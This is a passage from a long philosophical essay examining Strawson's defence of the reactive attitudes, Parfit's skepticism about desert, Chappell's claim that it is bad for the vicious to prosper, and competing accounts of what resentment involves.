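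He supports this with two examples. A child gradually becomes a fair target of resentment, and Strawson thought it grotesque to suppose that she gradually emerges from determinism. If determinism is true, it's as true of her in adulthood as in childhood. A psychoanalyst suspends blame towards a patient and hopes that treatment will make this unnecessary. If the analyst suspended blame because earlier causes determine the patient's behaviour, treatment could never make this unnecessary, since earlier causes will still determine the patient's behaviour after the cure. The examples show convincingly that we don't at present exempt anyone because of determinism, but they don't show that we shouldn't.

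### A reason that isn't on the list

Rajendra Prasad pointed out that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Suppose a university accepts late essays from students who were ill or who lost a relative. A student whose house flooded was in neither situation, but it doesn't follow that she should lose marks. Similarly, determinism may be a reason to give up resentment even if it supplies none of the familiar reasons. Strawson could insist that the familiar reasons are the only ones, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove. De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path* (2022), a study of Strawson's neglected later writings, quotes his 1995 reply, in which he accepted that the argument was "either invalid or question-begging".

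Other critics ask why the familiar excuses work. As De Mesel reports, Fischer points out that Strawson's list includes "He couldn't help it", said of someone who fell because another person pushed him. On Strawson's account, the push excuses him because it shows that he meant no harm. A skeptic will answer that it excuses him because he couldn't avoid what he did, and that if determinism is true, nobody can ever avoid what they do.

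Both explanations fit the man who fell, so we need cases in which someone shows ill will but couldn't have acted otherwise. Frankfurt's case of Jones is one, and it supports Strawson, since it's natural to blame Jones for shooting Smith. The case of the manipulated Plum supports the skeptic, because Plum shows ill will towards White and many people still hesitate to blame him. Strawson might say that Plum isn't himself when the neuroscientists press their button. He can't say this about the story in which they program Plum at the beginning of his life, since that Plum had no earlier self for the programming to replace. Strawson's other exemptions don't apply to that Plum either, because he gets on with people well enough.

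The skeptic can also draw on Strawson's remark that we tend to take the objective attitude towards, among others, people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances. Some people who had terrible childhoods are still capable of ordinary relationships. If we resent them less anyway, part of our reason seems to be that they had no say in what formed them, and nobody has a say in that. Strawson would presumably stress the word "peculiarly", but it isn't obvious why a misfortune should stop counting once everyone shares it.

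After conceding Prasad's point, Strawson argued as compatibilists usually do. De Mesel collects his conditions for acting freely: nothing compelled the person, she had the means and opportunity to act differently, she knew what she was doing and was aware of alternatives, and she chose in the light of her own beliefs and values. None of these conditions conflicts with determinism. Strawson also considered a man who could easily have helped someone and didn't. If the man's friend explains that helping wasn't in his nature, we think worse of the man. People do react this way, though a skeptic will reply that this is because we forget to ask where his nature came from.

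De Mesel thinks the original lecture still adds an explanation of why these conditions matter. We have a concept of responsibility because we care whether other people wish us well or ill, so we should understand each condition in the sense relevant to that concern. Whether somebody threatened Dana is relevant, but whether her lie was inevitable before she was born is not. Opponents would then have to show that under determinism nobody ever acts from good or ill will, which is very hard to believe.

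This is a good defence of Omar's indignation, but Parfit and Galen Strawson can accept it and still deny that showing ill will is enough to make someone deserve to suffer. P. F. Strawson later answered, in a remark De Mesel quotes, that "ultimate responsibility" of the kind they have in mind is "neither here nor there".

### Feelings we can't give up

Strawson doubted that we could stop resenting and thanking people even if determinism gave us a reason to. He allowed that a world without these attitudes isn't absolutely inconceivable, but he thought our commitment to ordinary relationships was too deep for a theory to dislodge. McKenna and Russell quote his later claim that our disposition to such attitudes is "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unjustified in principle.

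Even if this is true, it doesn't show that Omar is right to resent Dana. A man's inability to stop being afraid of flying isn't evidence that his plane is in danger. If "ought" implies "can", nobody is obliged to give up resentment altogether, but this excuses Omar's anger without giving him a reason for it. He may also be able to give up this particular anger, even if he can't give up anger altogether.

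Paul Russell, as De Mesel explains, makes a related distinction between the human liability to resentment and particular instances of it. He agrees with Strawson that the liability needs no justification, but it may still be that no instance of resentment is justified. Nobody has to justify being able to feel fear, yet everyone who is afraid of ghosts is making a mistake. The skeptic thinks everyone who feels resentment is making a similar mistake.

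Strawson compared the reactive attitudes with induction, our habit of drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Hume showed that this habit doesn't rest on reason, yet we keep it and correct particular inferences. Similarly, Strawson thought we can criticise Omar from within the practice for resenting the wrong person, but the practice as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. However, someone who doubts induction has no other way to predict anything, whereas someone who doubts resentment still has the rest of morality, including the conviction that it's unfair to make people suffer for what wasn't up to them. We also seem to rely on that conviction within the practice, when we excuse people.

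Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) describes two common readings of Strawson's argument. On the first, we are psychologically incapable of giving up the attitudes. On the second, nobody can use notions that a practice creates to question the whole practice. The second seems too strong, because a court can discover by its own rules that all its convictions were unsound, for instance if its only laboratory invented all the evidence.

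Hieronymi finds neither reading sufficient, because neither explains why Strawson twice accuses his opponent of some kind of contradiction. His remark that abnormality can't be universal is presumably one of these accusations. It would be a problem for someone who claimed that determinism makes everybody abnormal, but Parfit never claimed that.

### What we would gain and lose

If we did have a godlike choice about whether to keep the reactive attitudes, Strawson thought the rational way to decide would be to ask how much richer or poorer human life would be without them, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. He added that people who think it would be rational to give up the attitudes if determinism were true have never managed to explain why it would be rational to keep them if determinism were false.

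That is a fair challenge to a libertarian such as Kane. It doesn't trouble Parfit or Galen Strawson, who think the falsity of determinism wouldn't help. P. F. Strawson knew of this position and called its holders genuine moral sceptics, but he replied in only one short paragraph, accusing them of reading metaphysics into notions that don't contain it.

Bennett thinks the lecture's greatest achievement was to show that "Ought we to retain praise and blame?" could be a practical question. He finds that question easy to answer, because a life without such feelings would be desolate. How much friendship and love would suffer without them is partly a matter of evidence. But even if they would suffer badly, this may not answer the pessimist's question, just as belief in a just afterlife might make people happier without being true. If Omar's resentment involves taking Dana to deserve something,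 the value of resentment to human life in general doesn't show that she deserves it, or that the arrangement is fair to her.

The pessimist made the same complaint about the optimist. McGeer (2014) does read Strawson as an avowed consequentialist, though one who also relies on our natural attitudes and everyday practices. On this reading, Strawson still differs from Schlick in which consequences he counts, since Schlick is concerned with how people will behave and Strawson with whether they could have ordinary relationships at all.

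Strawson also compares only a life with all the reactive attitudes and a life with none. Bennett points out that a life could include some of them and not others. Some people would like to lose resentment and anger and keep gratitude and love. The poet W. B. Yeats wanted to cast out remorse but keep his indignation. Bennett doesn't endorse either ideal, but he is unimpressed by the objection that you can't really love someone you never get angry with, because men have also believed that you can't really love a woman you never beat. Parfit wanted to keep gratitude and indignation and lose only ill will, and Strawson's comparison gives us no reason to think that would make life worse.

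### Whether resentment contains a belief about desert

These objections assume that when Omar resents Dana he believes something about her that could be false. Bennett denies that Omar needs any belief about desert. He pictures a large circle outside which reactive feelings are inappropriate. Inside it they are generally permissible but never required, though we should sometimes suppress them because they would do harm. For Bennett, Omar's indignation expresses his emotional make-up and isn't a perception of Dana's blameworthiness. On another day he might have felt less. So there is no fact about desert for the skeptic to deny.

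On this view, people who find the skeptic persuasive are misreading a change in their own feelings. When Omar thinks hard about what caused Dana's lie, his anger fades, and he takes this for a discovery that she isn't to blame. His anger also fades if he considers that perhaps nothing made her lie inevitable, because he is still examining her as a natural object. Bennett thinks this is why both determinism and its opposite seem to threaten responsibility. He quotes the narrator of Dostoyevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose anger breaks down as he looks at it until the insult seems like a toothache, for which nobody is to blame. According to Bennett, looking makes the anger fade, regardless of what one finds.

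This probably describes many readers of the Basic Argument. But Omar's anger would also fade if he found out that Dana had believed her story, and it would fade because of what he found. Bennett admits that he can't explain how thinking about causes dispels a feeling without showing it to be misplaced. He argues that it must work this way, since we can't be obliged to give up something whose loss would make life so much worse. That argument works only if the question is a practical one.

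The claim that reactive feelings are never required is also hard to accept for gratitude. If Omar felt nothing towards Mei after her three evenings of work, we would think he was ungrateful, not just that he had a different temperament.

Bennett extends his account to punishment. We are usually reluctant to hurt one person for the benefit of many. Indignation at a thief reduces this reluctance, but we feel no indignation at an innocent person, so we remain reluctant to hurt her. Bennett also holds that we should never punish anyone more harshly than would do the most good, which makes his conclusions resemble Parfit's. But he does better at explaining why people are willing to punish thieves than at justifying the punishment, since anger can also make us less reluctant to do things we shouldn't do.

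Bennett concedes that many people do think of desert as a matter of objective fact, so his account removes part of their concept. Strawson considered this sort of difficulty in 1980, when he asked whether our ordinary concept of something consists only in how we use it or also includes the "reflective accretions" that gather around it (quoted in Paul Russell's *Responsibility After ‘Morality’*). The belief that wrongdoers made themselves what they are could well be an accretion, because Omar can accept some excuses and reject others without it.

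The belief that Dana deserves to feel bad is harder to treat this way. Strawson wrote that indignation involves a partial withdrawal of good will, and that this withdrawal modifies our general demand that other people be spared suffering. If he is right, Parfit hasn't really kept indignation, because Parfit thought Omar must go on wishing Dana well.

### Being responsible as being a fitting target

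Some philosophers have drawn from the lecture a theory of what responsibility is. According to this theory, called response-dependence, Dana is responsible for the lie because she is a fitting target of resentment. Compatibilists usually say instead that it's fitting for Omar to resent her because she is responsible.

Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, explains David Shoemaker's comparison with humour. Some theorists have tried to explain what makes things funny without mentioning amusement, for instance by appealing to a clash with our expectations. Shoemaker suggests that a joke is funny because it merits amusement. People can laugh at a joke that doesn't merit it, so their laughter alone doesn't make it funny. Similarly, Dana's knowledge, control and ill will matter to blame because a properly functioning sense of anger responds to them.

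The idea of merit also helps with an objection about babies. If being responsible depended on whom people happened to resent, newborn babies would be responsible in a society that resented them. Response-dependence avoids this by requiring that the resentment be fitting. But then we need to know why it isn't fitting to resent a baby. If the reason is that babies can't understand what they do to other people, this seems to explain by itself why they aren't responsible.

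Scholars disagree about whether Strawson held the response-dependence theory. *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and the Problem of Blame* argues that later philosophers projected it onto him. De Mesel notes that Strawson's later list of conditions for responsibility doesn't mention the reactive attitudes, which Strawson used to explain why we have the concept of responsibility. In any case, response-dependence doesn't refute the skeptic, who can accept it and add that resentment is never fitting towards someone who didn't make herself.

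Shawn Wang has argued that the theory can't account for partial responsibility. In an example of his that Carty discusses, Heru and Henry both steal from Ann, but Heru is slightly less morally competent than Henry and therefore slightly less responsible. Human emotions are too coarse for Ann's resentment to reflect such a small difference, so facts about fitting resentment can't be what makes Heru less responsible.

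Carty replies that emotions vary more finely than Wang thinks. Fear moves us differently depending on a threat's size, speed and distance, which it must do to get us to safety reliably. Parents also adjust their resentment as a child grows. Strawson noticed that they can take neither the objective attitude nor the full range of reactive attitudes towards her, and that they shift gradually from the first to the second. Carty therefore restates the theory so that a person is blameworthy to a certain degree because she is a fitting target of resentment to that degree.

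Carty claims only that our feelings can sometimes reflect such small differences. This answers Wang if he thinks they never can, but the theory has to explain every difference in responsibility, including those our feelings never reflect. It may be better to say that Ann's actual feelings don't matter. One joke can be slightly funnier than another even if nobody laughs louder at it, and it can be fitting to resent Heru slightly less even if Ann can't adjust her resentment so precisely. Likewise, if Dana's upbringing made it a little harder for her to see what was wrong with lying, Omar has a little less reason to resent her, whether or not he can resent her a little less.

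## Whether it is bad when the vicious prosper

Suppose nobody ever finds out that Dana lied about Omar. She gets the promotion she wanted, stays as envious and indifferent as she was, and enjoys thirty years of good health and interesting work. Strawson would ask how people would feel about her if they knew the truth. But we can also leave their feelings aside and ask whether it's bad that Dana is so happy.

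Chappell thinks it is bad when the vicious prosper, and this is his main reply to Parfit in the post on Philosophy, et cetera. In his view, it is better, other things being equal, for vicious people (people of bad character) to be miserable than happy. He calls happiness that doesn't suit a person's character a mismatch between virtue and welfare, and he thinks such mismatches are bad in themselves. This needn't mean that anyone should try to make a vicious person miserable, since there may be stronger reasons to leave that person alone.

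Chappell finds the notion of desert "a bit slippery" and makes his claim without it. So even if Parfit is right that Dana can't deserve to suffer because she isn't responsible for her envy, it could still be bad that she flourishes. On Chappell's view, it matters only that she is vicious, not how she became so. If Chappell is right, Parfit's ban on ill will doesn't follow from his skepticism about desert. Omar could wish Dana unhappiness simply because it would be better if she were unhappy.

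### Kant, Moore and Ross

Kant made a similar claim in a passage of the *Groundwork* that Nayfeld quotes. He wrote that an impartial spectator could never be satisfied to see everything go well forever for someone without a trace of good will. Kant also believed that people freely choose their basic characters, so he could accept Parfit's requirement and still think that the vicious deserve to suffer.

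In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that pain and vicious states of mind are both bad, but that adding a moderate amount of pain to a vicious state of mind could make the whole less bad than the vice alone. He left open whether the whole could ever be positively good.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross asked his readers to compare two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the other, the reverse is true. He thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better. Ross gives Chappell more support than Kant does, because Ross didn't mention where anybody's virtue came from.

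### How much the two worlds prove

Ross's comparison is persuasive, but it supports less than Chappell needs. Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, describes two positions that are consistent with it. Suppose a factory explosion has injured Amos and Boris, and we have only one dose of painkiller. If neither man is to blame, we should toss a coin. If Boris carelessly caused the explosion, most people would give the dose to Amos. But they may also think that if we had two doses, it would be better to help both men. Kagan's moderates think this is true even if Boris caused the explosion on purpose, because they think no one deserves to suffer, however vicious. Retributivists think that if Boris is vicious enough, it's better to leave him in pain.

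Kagan expresses the difference with what he calls a culpability multiplier. We multiply each person's happiness by a number that depends on how vicious she is. A blameless person has a multiplier of 1. Moderates give vicious people a lower multiplier, but only retributivists allow it to be negative.

Suppose Mei's multiplier is 1 and Dana's is 0.5, and each woman's happiness can be either 10 or −10. If Mei is happy and Dana is miserable, the total is 10 − 5 = 5. If Dana is happy and Mei is miserable, it's −10 + 5 = −5. So a moderate agrees with Ross about which of these worlds is better, but a world in which both are happy is better still, with a total of 15. If Dana's multiplier is instead −0.3, the total is 7 if both are happy and 13 if only Mei is, so Dana's misery makes the outcome better.

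Chappell thinks it's better for vicious people to be miserable than happy, so he needs negative multipliers. Ross's worlds can't show that any multipliers are negative, because the worlds differ in the happiness of both the virtuous and the vicious.

Parfit goes further than the moderates in the opposite direction. He thought that no one can deserve to be less happy and that a criminal's well-being matters as much as ours, so he seems to have to give everyone a multiplier of 1. He would then have to toss a coin to decide whether to help Amos first or a man who blew up the factory to hurt him, which is hard to accept. Parfit might reply that it's fairer for the pain to fall on the man who could have avoided it by choosing differently, as a defender of his view of punishment might also say. That would explain why we help Amos first without implying that the other man's pain is any less bad.

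To find out whether anyone has a negative multiplier, we have to change one person's happiness and keep everything else the same. *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox* describes a test of this kind that Larry Temkin proposed. In it, an unremorseful Hitler is enjoying a happy afterlife and then catches a cold. Anyone who thinks the cold makes things even slightly better agrees with Chappell.

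The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* uses a more realistic case to explain the appeal of retributivism. A judge has to sentence a rapist who has since become incapable of further violence because of illness. She could secretly let him live in comfort on a tropical island, as long as he occasionally poses in prison clothes for a video that will deter other people. Many people think this would be unjust even if nobody ever found out. But some of them may be objecting to the fraud, or to giving a rapist a better life than most of his neighbours have. A cleaner test would be to ask whether they would also object if he lived an ordinary, moderately happy life at home.

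### Believers in a just Hell

Parfit discussed people who reject his requirement that we be responsible for how we are. These people believe that God could justly send us to suffer in Hell even though our acts are causally inevitable. Some of them admit they can't understand how this could be just, and say that God's justice is incomprehensible. Parfit answered that we have no reason to expect such moral truths to be incomprehensible.

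Chappell complains that Parfit has picked the weakest reason for rejecting the requirement, which is religion. Someone can think it's bad if Dana flourishes without believing in God or finding her own view mysterious. Chappell admits that he probably couldn't argue for this view, but he says that nobody can do much to argue that pain is bad in itself either, and that both claims are "just bedrock".

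The complaint is fair, because Parfit's answer works only against someone who appeals to a mystery. The comparison with pain is less convincing. People in severe pain can tell that it's bad, and hardly anyone disputes this, but thoughtful people do dispute the claim about Dana. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon finds it "morally repugnant" to suppose that suffering could be good in itself. Desert raises a similar difficulty. Piovarchy (2025), in *Responsibility and Desert*, a review of a book by McKenna, observes that it's hard even to assess whether people basically deserve blame, because any reason we give may just introduce another bedrock claim. When people disagree about such claims, they can still ask what a claim implies about particular cases, as readers of Chappell's post did.

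### Sam's headache

A commenter called Nick described a man named Sam, who is virtuous and exactly as happy as suits his virtue. Then a cancerous tumour makes Sam less virtuous, so he is happier than suits his character. Later he gets a headache, which reduces the mismatch. Nick thinks the headache obviously wasn't good in any way, but someone who thinks mismatches are bad in themselves seems to have to say that it was good in some way.

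If we answer that vice caused by a tumour doesn't count, we have to explain why vice caused by genes or bad parenting does, and Nick thinks this is hopeless. Chappell agrees, and thinks a person who is vicious because of a tumour is no less vicious for it. He offers three other replies.

Sam's earlier character may matter. Chappell thinks that when a person's character declines from within, the decline damages the story of her life. When something external transforms her character, the change is merely tragic and doesn't reflect badly on who she was before. We might be glad to see Sam suffer if we regard him after the tumour as a new person, but if we regard him as the same person, we might not wish him ill, out of respect for the good man he used to be.

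This works for Sam only because he used to be good. A man who has had such a tumour since birth and has been cruel all his life has no better earlier self for us to respect, so on Chappell's view it would be good if he got a headache. Many people will find this as hard to believe as the original verdict about Sam. Professor Plum is in much the same position in the story where neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life. People who hesitate to blame him in that story will probably also hesitate to welcome his headaches.

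Chappell also suggests there may be a baseline of decency above which more happiness is always better. If the tumour changed Sam from a very good man into a fairly good one, we needn't want him to suffer at all. This seems right, but it doesn't help if the tumour grows and Sam becomes cruel.

The remaining suggestion is that it may matter whether a harm results from the person's own bad actions, as punishment does and a headache usually doesn't. Chappell is less inclined to accept this one, remarking that he will "take whatever Hitler-suffering" he can get, though he adds that he may just be vindictive. But it fits how many people feel about someone like Dana. Omar might find it satisfying if her lie came to light and she lost the promotion because of it, but not if she caught flu. If this is what we care about, though, mismatches aren't bad in themselves, and what matters is what follows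 from Dana's act. That is very close to desert, and Parfit would ask again how she could deserve it.

Nick also has an explanation of why the mismatch claim attracts people. Suppose we think justice requires a high minimum wage, but only because we assume it helps the poor. If it actually puts them out of work, we needn't keep respecting our intuition. Similarly, we may want the vicious to suffer only because we assume, falsely, that they are responsible for being vicious. The case of Sam supports this, since our wish disappears as soon as we hear about a cause he obviously didn't choose. Chappell can reply that his own intuition survives when he reflects that nobody creates herself. Even if his does, not everyone's does, and someone whose intuition fades has no reason to trust it over Parfit's premise.

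### Endless suffering and other odd matches

Another commenter asked Chappell to compare two outcomes. In the first, Hitler is immortal and suffers enormously forever. In the second, he lives an ordinary life after his crimes and never harms anyone again. Many people prefer the first. But after perhaps a trillion years Hitler will have suffered more than all his victims put together, and he will go on suffering, so anyone who prefers this outcome has chosen the larger mismatch. The commenter guessed that we can't help thinking of Hitler as dangerous, even when we are told that he isn't.

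Chappell considers three responses. Hitler may have been so bad that no amount of suffering is more than he deserves. Or the badness of a mismatch between what someone deserves and what he gets may depend more on differences near zero, so that it is worse for Hitler to suffer nothing when he deserves a vast amount than to suffer infinitely when he deserves only a vast amount. Or we may be bad at imagining large numbers, and so miss that the gap between a trillion and infinity is larger than the gap between zero and a trillion. Chappell suspects that the truth combines the last two.

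If no amount is too much, a finite wrong can merit infinite suffering, the kind of doctrine about Hell that Chappell calls the weakest reason for his view. Giving more weight to differences near zero avoids this, but then once Hitler has suffered for a trillion years, a trillion more would hardly worsen the mismatch. To explain why the pain should stop, Chappell would have to count it as bad in its own right. It seems more plausible that we are bad at reasoning about large numbers. This barely weakens his general claim, since Dana's thirty comfortable years don't involve large numbers.

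In *Deservingness Transfers*, Skarsaune raises a problem that doesn't depend on large numbers. Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice are stranded on a desert island, and we can't change how happy they are. But we can arrange for Nasty to find Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which will make her slightly more virtuous. This will unavoidably leave Nice with *The Art of the Deal*, which will make her slightly less virtuous. Each woman's character will then suit her happiness better. By a formula Skarsaune takes from Bradford Skow, the value of Nasty's happiness rises from 2.7 to 4.2, while the value of Nice's falls from 4.0 to 3.7. The total rises from 6.7 to 7.9, although neither woman is happier. By the same formula, this does more good than sending Nice a first aid kit that would make her a little happier.

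Skarsaune is arguing against people who also believe that we ought always to bring about the best outcome. Chappell could reply that it's wrong to corrupt Nice even if this improves the match. But it's odd to think that the better match improves anything. The bad thing about the island seems to be that Nice is unhappy, and making her less nice doesn't make her any happier.

### The evolutionary explanation

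Peter Singer gives a different reason to distrust retributive intuitions. He asks why we should think norms of punishment are true when we can understand why natural selection would produce them in social animals like us. Parfit uses a similar argument in the second volume of *On What Matters*. As Nayfeld reports, he thought that people who believe it's good for criminals to suffer are rationalising anger, ill will and the desire to return harm for harm, feelings we share with some other animals. Evolution can explain these feelings without implying that they are rational. The idea that resentment is useful is older than Darwin. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared sudden resentment to a weapon that deters attackers and works faster than reason.

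Chappell answers that a belief's origin doesn't show that it is false, only that we have reason to examine it more closely. He would give up a belief that he found conflicted with more plausible general principles, as many historical prejudices did. When he examines the two beliefs, he loses confidence in the sourcehood requirement but not in the badness of mismatches. He is also fairly sure that he can tell the difference between wanting wrongdoers to suffer because of the effects and wanting it for its own sake.

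Nayfeld agrees that the argument commits a genetic fallacy, and adds that Parfit rejected such arguments elsewhere. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit wrote that an evolutionary explanation of a belief neither supports nor undermines it, and in the second volume of *On What Matters* he denied that a moral belief loses credibility because it helped communities survive.

These passages are easier to reconcile than Nayfeld thinks. Parfit wrote only that knowing how this particular belief evolved might help to discredit it. An explanation can be neutral by itself and still help discredit a belief when combined with a further premise, such as that we would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Our ancestors benefited from seeing cliffs because the cliffs were there. But if they benefited from hurting cheats, it was because cheats learned to leave them alone, which would have happened even if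 there was nothing good about the cheats' pain.

The same could be said about the belief that pain is bad, since animals that avoid pain survive longer whether or not it's bad. But here we have other evidence, because we know how pain feels. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) explains Parfit's thought that pain matters because of how it feels, and that it feels no less bad when someone else has it. Dana's toothache hurts as much as Mei's. Chappell can say that Dana's vice is a more important difference than merely being someone else, but nothing in the experience of toothache supports him. So the evolutionary argument weakens his claim about Dana more than the claim that pain is bad, though it refutes neither.

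Chappell has since written about the subject more cautiously. *Parfit's Ethics*, his opinionated guide, discusses where he thinks Parfit went wrong but has no section on free will or desert. In *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a textbook chapter, Chappell and Meissner (2023) ask whether we would toss a coin to decide if Gandhi or Hitler should get an extra happy day. They expect that most readers wouldn't, and that some would prefer Hitler to suffer. But they note that skeptics about free will consider such judgments an illusion, and they don't try to settle the matter. They add that it makes little practical difference, because nobody doubts the innocence of those we can help most, such as future generations and animals in factory farms. Chappell seems to be more cautious because he is writing a textbook, not because he has changed his mind. Still, he and Meissner treat the truth of skepticism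 as a threat to these judgments, whereas in 2010 Chappell thought that the origin of a person's vice was irrelevant to them.

### Deserving what it isn't good to get

Chappell thinks it can be good that someone suffers whether or not she deserves it. Hanna (2012), in *Two Claims About Desert*, argues that someone can deserve to suffer even if it isn't good that she does. In Hanna's example, Johnny, a student at a party, jumps off the roof with a sheet for a parachute, aiming for a spot near the beer, and breaks his ankle. It's natural to say he deserved it, but it was bad that he broke his ankle, and nobody had even a weak reason to break it for its own sake.

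To explain how Johnny's desert could matter without making his injury good, Hanna adapts Fred Feldman's idea that desert can make a harm less bad. If Jenny breaks her ankle through no fault of her own, this is worse than what happened to Johnny, and we have more reason to help and sympathise with her. In Kagan's terms, Johnny's multiplier is lower than Jenny's but still positive.

In a darker case, a general has innocent dissidents tortured and killed, and rebels later do the same to her. If deserved harm is always good, then either her torture was good in itself or she didn't deserve it. If she didn't deserve it, it's hard to explain why what she suffered seems less bad than what her victims suffered. Someone might answer that she deserved some smaller harm, but that wouldn't easily explain a case where the rebels also torture a generalissimo who did even worse things. His torture seems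 less bad than hers, although both have suffered more than the proposed limit. Hanna can say that both deserved what they got, that both events were terrible, and that desert weakened the reasons against them to different degrees.

Many philosophers would deny that this is desert at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the view that the notion of desert implies a reason to give people what they deserve. Hanna also admits that he has no argument against people who find some good in the general's suffering but think that its badness outweighs it. And he sets aside the view that nobody deserves anything bad, so he doesn't answer Parfit. But Hanna shows that someone can reject Parfit's view of desert without wanting the vicious to suffer. Omar could think that Dana deserves a miserable month and still be sorry if she has one.

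### From ill will to resentment

If Chappell is right about mismatches, Omar may feel something that Parfit forbids. *Fittingness* (Chappell 2012) draws on an analysis of value on which, roughly, something is good if it's fitting to want it. So if it's better for Dana to be miserable than happy, it's fitting for Omar to want her to be miserable, which is ill will in Parfit's sense.

Even if Dana's happiness is bad in itself, it doesn't follow that resentment is fitting. Her happiness would be bad from everyone's point of view, so a stranger who knows what she is like would have as much reason to regret it as Omar has. But only Omar can resent the lie as a wrong done to him. The badness of a mismatch between happiness and character also depends on what a person is like, while resentment responds to what she did. It would be just as bad if an equally envious woman who never harmed Omar flourished,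 but he would have nothing to resent her for. If Mei, who is as kind as ever, once betrayed him in a weak moment, he might well resent it, although nobody would think it bad that she is happy. If Dana had been wretched all along, her misery would match her character, but Omar would still have lost his job because of her lie.

The difference is clearest when someone reforms. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, the narrator committed a murder last week and has since become virtuous. Many people think he ought to be punished even if it would benefit nobody. A concern about mismatches doesn't support this belief, since his character is now good. If Dana became as kind as Mei without ever apologising to Omar, Chappell's claim would give Omar no reason to wish her ill, but he might reasonably still be angry.

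Chappell's claim would matter more for resentment if resentment included ill will. P. F. Strawson thought the two were connected. *The Retributive Sentiments* (2020) explains that he linked the moral reactive attitudes with our disposition to inflict harm on wrongdoers. If he was right, Omar's resentment is partly a wish that Dana suffer, and Chappell's claim would answer Parfit's objection to that wish. Omar would still need another justification for holding the lie against her.

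## Whether resentment requires deserved suffering

On Parfit's view, Omar may be indignant with Dana but may not wish her ill. Whether he may also resent her depends on what resentment is. If it includes hoping that her life goes badly, or believing that she deserves to suffer, Parfit has to rule it out. If it includes neither, his argument gives Omar no reason to stop resenting her.

Hoping that someone suffers is different from believing that he deserves to. An envious shopkeeper may hope that his rival goes bankrupt without thinking the rival deserves it, and a judge may think a thief deserves prison but be sorry to send him there.

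It's hard to tell by introspection whether resentment contains either, so it helps to ask what would satisfy it. Suppose Dana writes to Omar in a casual tone, admitting that she lied, saying she has told the manager the truth, and promising never to do it again. Omar now has a corrected record and a promise he has reason to believe. Most people in his position would still be furious.

### Wanting the wrongdoer to suffer

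Perhaps Omar is furious because he wanted Dana to suffer and she evidently isn't. *The Passions of Punishment* (2009) applies P. F. Strawson's claim about withdrawn good will to resentment, and counts a willingness to have the wrongdoer suffer as part of the feeling. On this view, Parfit would have to forbid resentment altogether.

But being willing that someone suffer is different from wanting it. A father who takes his daughter to have a tooth pulled is willing that she suffer. Strawson wrote of a readiness "to acquiesce" in the suffering that punishment involves, and Parfit would acquiesce in some of it for the sake of deterrence. Parfit would object only if Omar acquiesced because he had stopped caring about Dana's pain. Strawson probably had this kind of acquiescence in mind, since he was describing a withdrawal of good will, and the father hasn't withdrawn any from his daughter.

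But it isn't clear that resentment has to include this. If Omar heard that Dana had broken her leg skiing, he might be pleased for a moment and then be as angry as before, because the leg has nothing to do with the lie. A remark by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, which Portmore quotes in *Deserving to Suffer*, explains the reaction to Dana's letter better. Rosen says that a wrongdoer who responds to blame with a sincere and cheerful promise to do better, but without guilt or remorse, frustrates "a desire implicit in resentment". On this account, Omar wants Dana to feel bad about what she did to him.

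Whether this desire is ill will depends on why Omar has it. He may want Dana to feel guilty because guilt hurts, or because he wants her to understand what she did and nobody can do that comfortably. Parfit forbade the first motive and explicitly allowed the second. Omar could find out which he has by asking himself how he would feel if Dana's guilt led her to give up the envy that had made her miserable for years, and she became happier than she had ever been. He would be disappointed if he had wanted her to suffer, but not if he had wanted her to understand.

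### Anger without the wish

R. Jay Wallace connects resentment with demands. Omar holds his colleagues to the demand that they not lie about him, and he resents Dana because he believes she violated it. This belief is true if Dana acted wrongly, as Parfit thinks she did, and it implies nothing about how well her life should go. Omar's anger may also bring an urge to hurt her, but he can have that urge without a settled wish for her harm, just as Parfit could want to kick his car without wishing it ill.

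If Wallace is right, Parfit can hold that resentment can be justified whether or not anyone deserves to suffer, as long as the hypothetical "could" is enough for obligation.

Pamela Hieronymi goes further than Wallace in separating resentment from questions about control. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she describes a man whose self-esteem depends on not having to compete with women as equals. He complains that his organisation must "lower our standards" to promote women, and doesn't notice that he has been holding women to higher standards than men. Hieronymi resents him, though she doesn't for a moment think he could avoid seeing things this way, since he would need a psychological overhaul that he can neither imagine nor carry out. She compares resentment with distrust. A man who can't help being disrespectful is still disrespectful, just as a man's inability to make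 himself reliable is no reason to trust him.

Hieronymi also denies that she resents the man in order to achieve anything. She is simply registering in her own emotions the threat that his outlook poses to her and other women. Her pride in her teenagers' accomplishments builds their self-esteem, but she can't be proud of them *in order to* build it. Similarly, resentment may discourage people from behaving badly, but nobody resents for that reason. She once described resentment as a protest, and now says more cautiously that it functions as one in social life.

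The comparison with distrust is persuasive up to a point. A skeptic could reply that we don't need to justify distrust to the person we distrust, who may be blameless, while people who are resented often complain that it's unfair. Hieronymi answers that the man is wrong to feel punished, because she isn't punishing him. This is convincing if her resentment is as restrained as she describes it. If Omar's resentment is like hers, Parfit's premises don't undermine it.

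Other philosophers think resentment is addressed to the wrongdoer. Coleen Macnamara describes it as a message by nature, even when nobody sends it, much as an unposted letter is still a letter. On this view, Omar's resentment is a call for Dana to acknowledge what she did, which includes feeling guilty. It doesn't follow that he thinks she deserves the pain of guilt, and Portmore lists Macnamara among the philosophers who doubt that wrongdoers deserve it.

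Michael McKenna, whose hard-line reply to Pereboom came up earlier, compares blame to a conversation. Dana's lie expressed how little Omar mattered, Omar replies by blaming her, and she may then apologise or try to explain herself. As Clarke explains in *Desert of Blame*, McKenna thinks that such blame tends to harm people by disrupting their ordinary social life, upsetting them and subjecting them to demands for an explanation. McKenna argues that it's good in itself for the blameworthy to suffer these limited harms, and that this is what deserving blame consists in. Parfit would deny that their suffering is good in itself.

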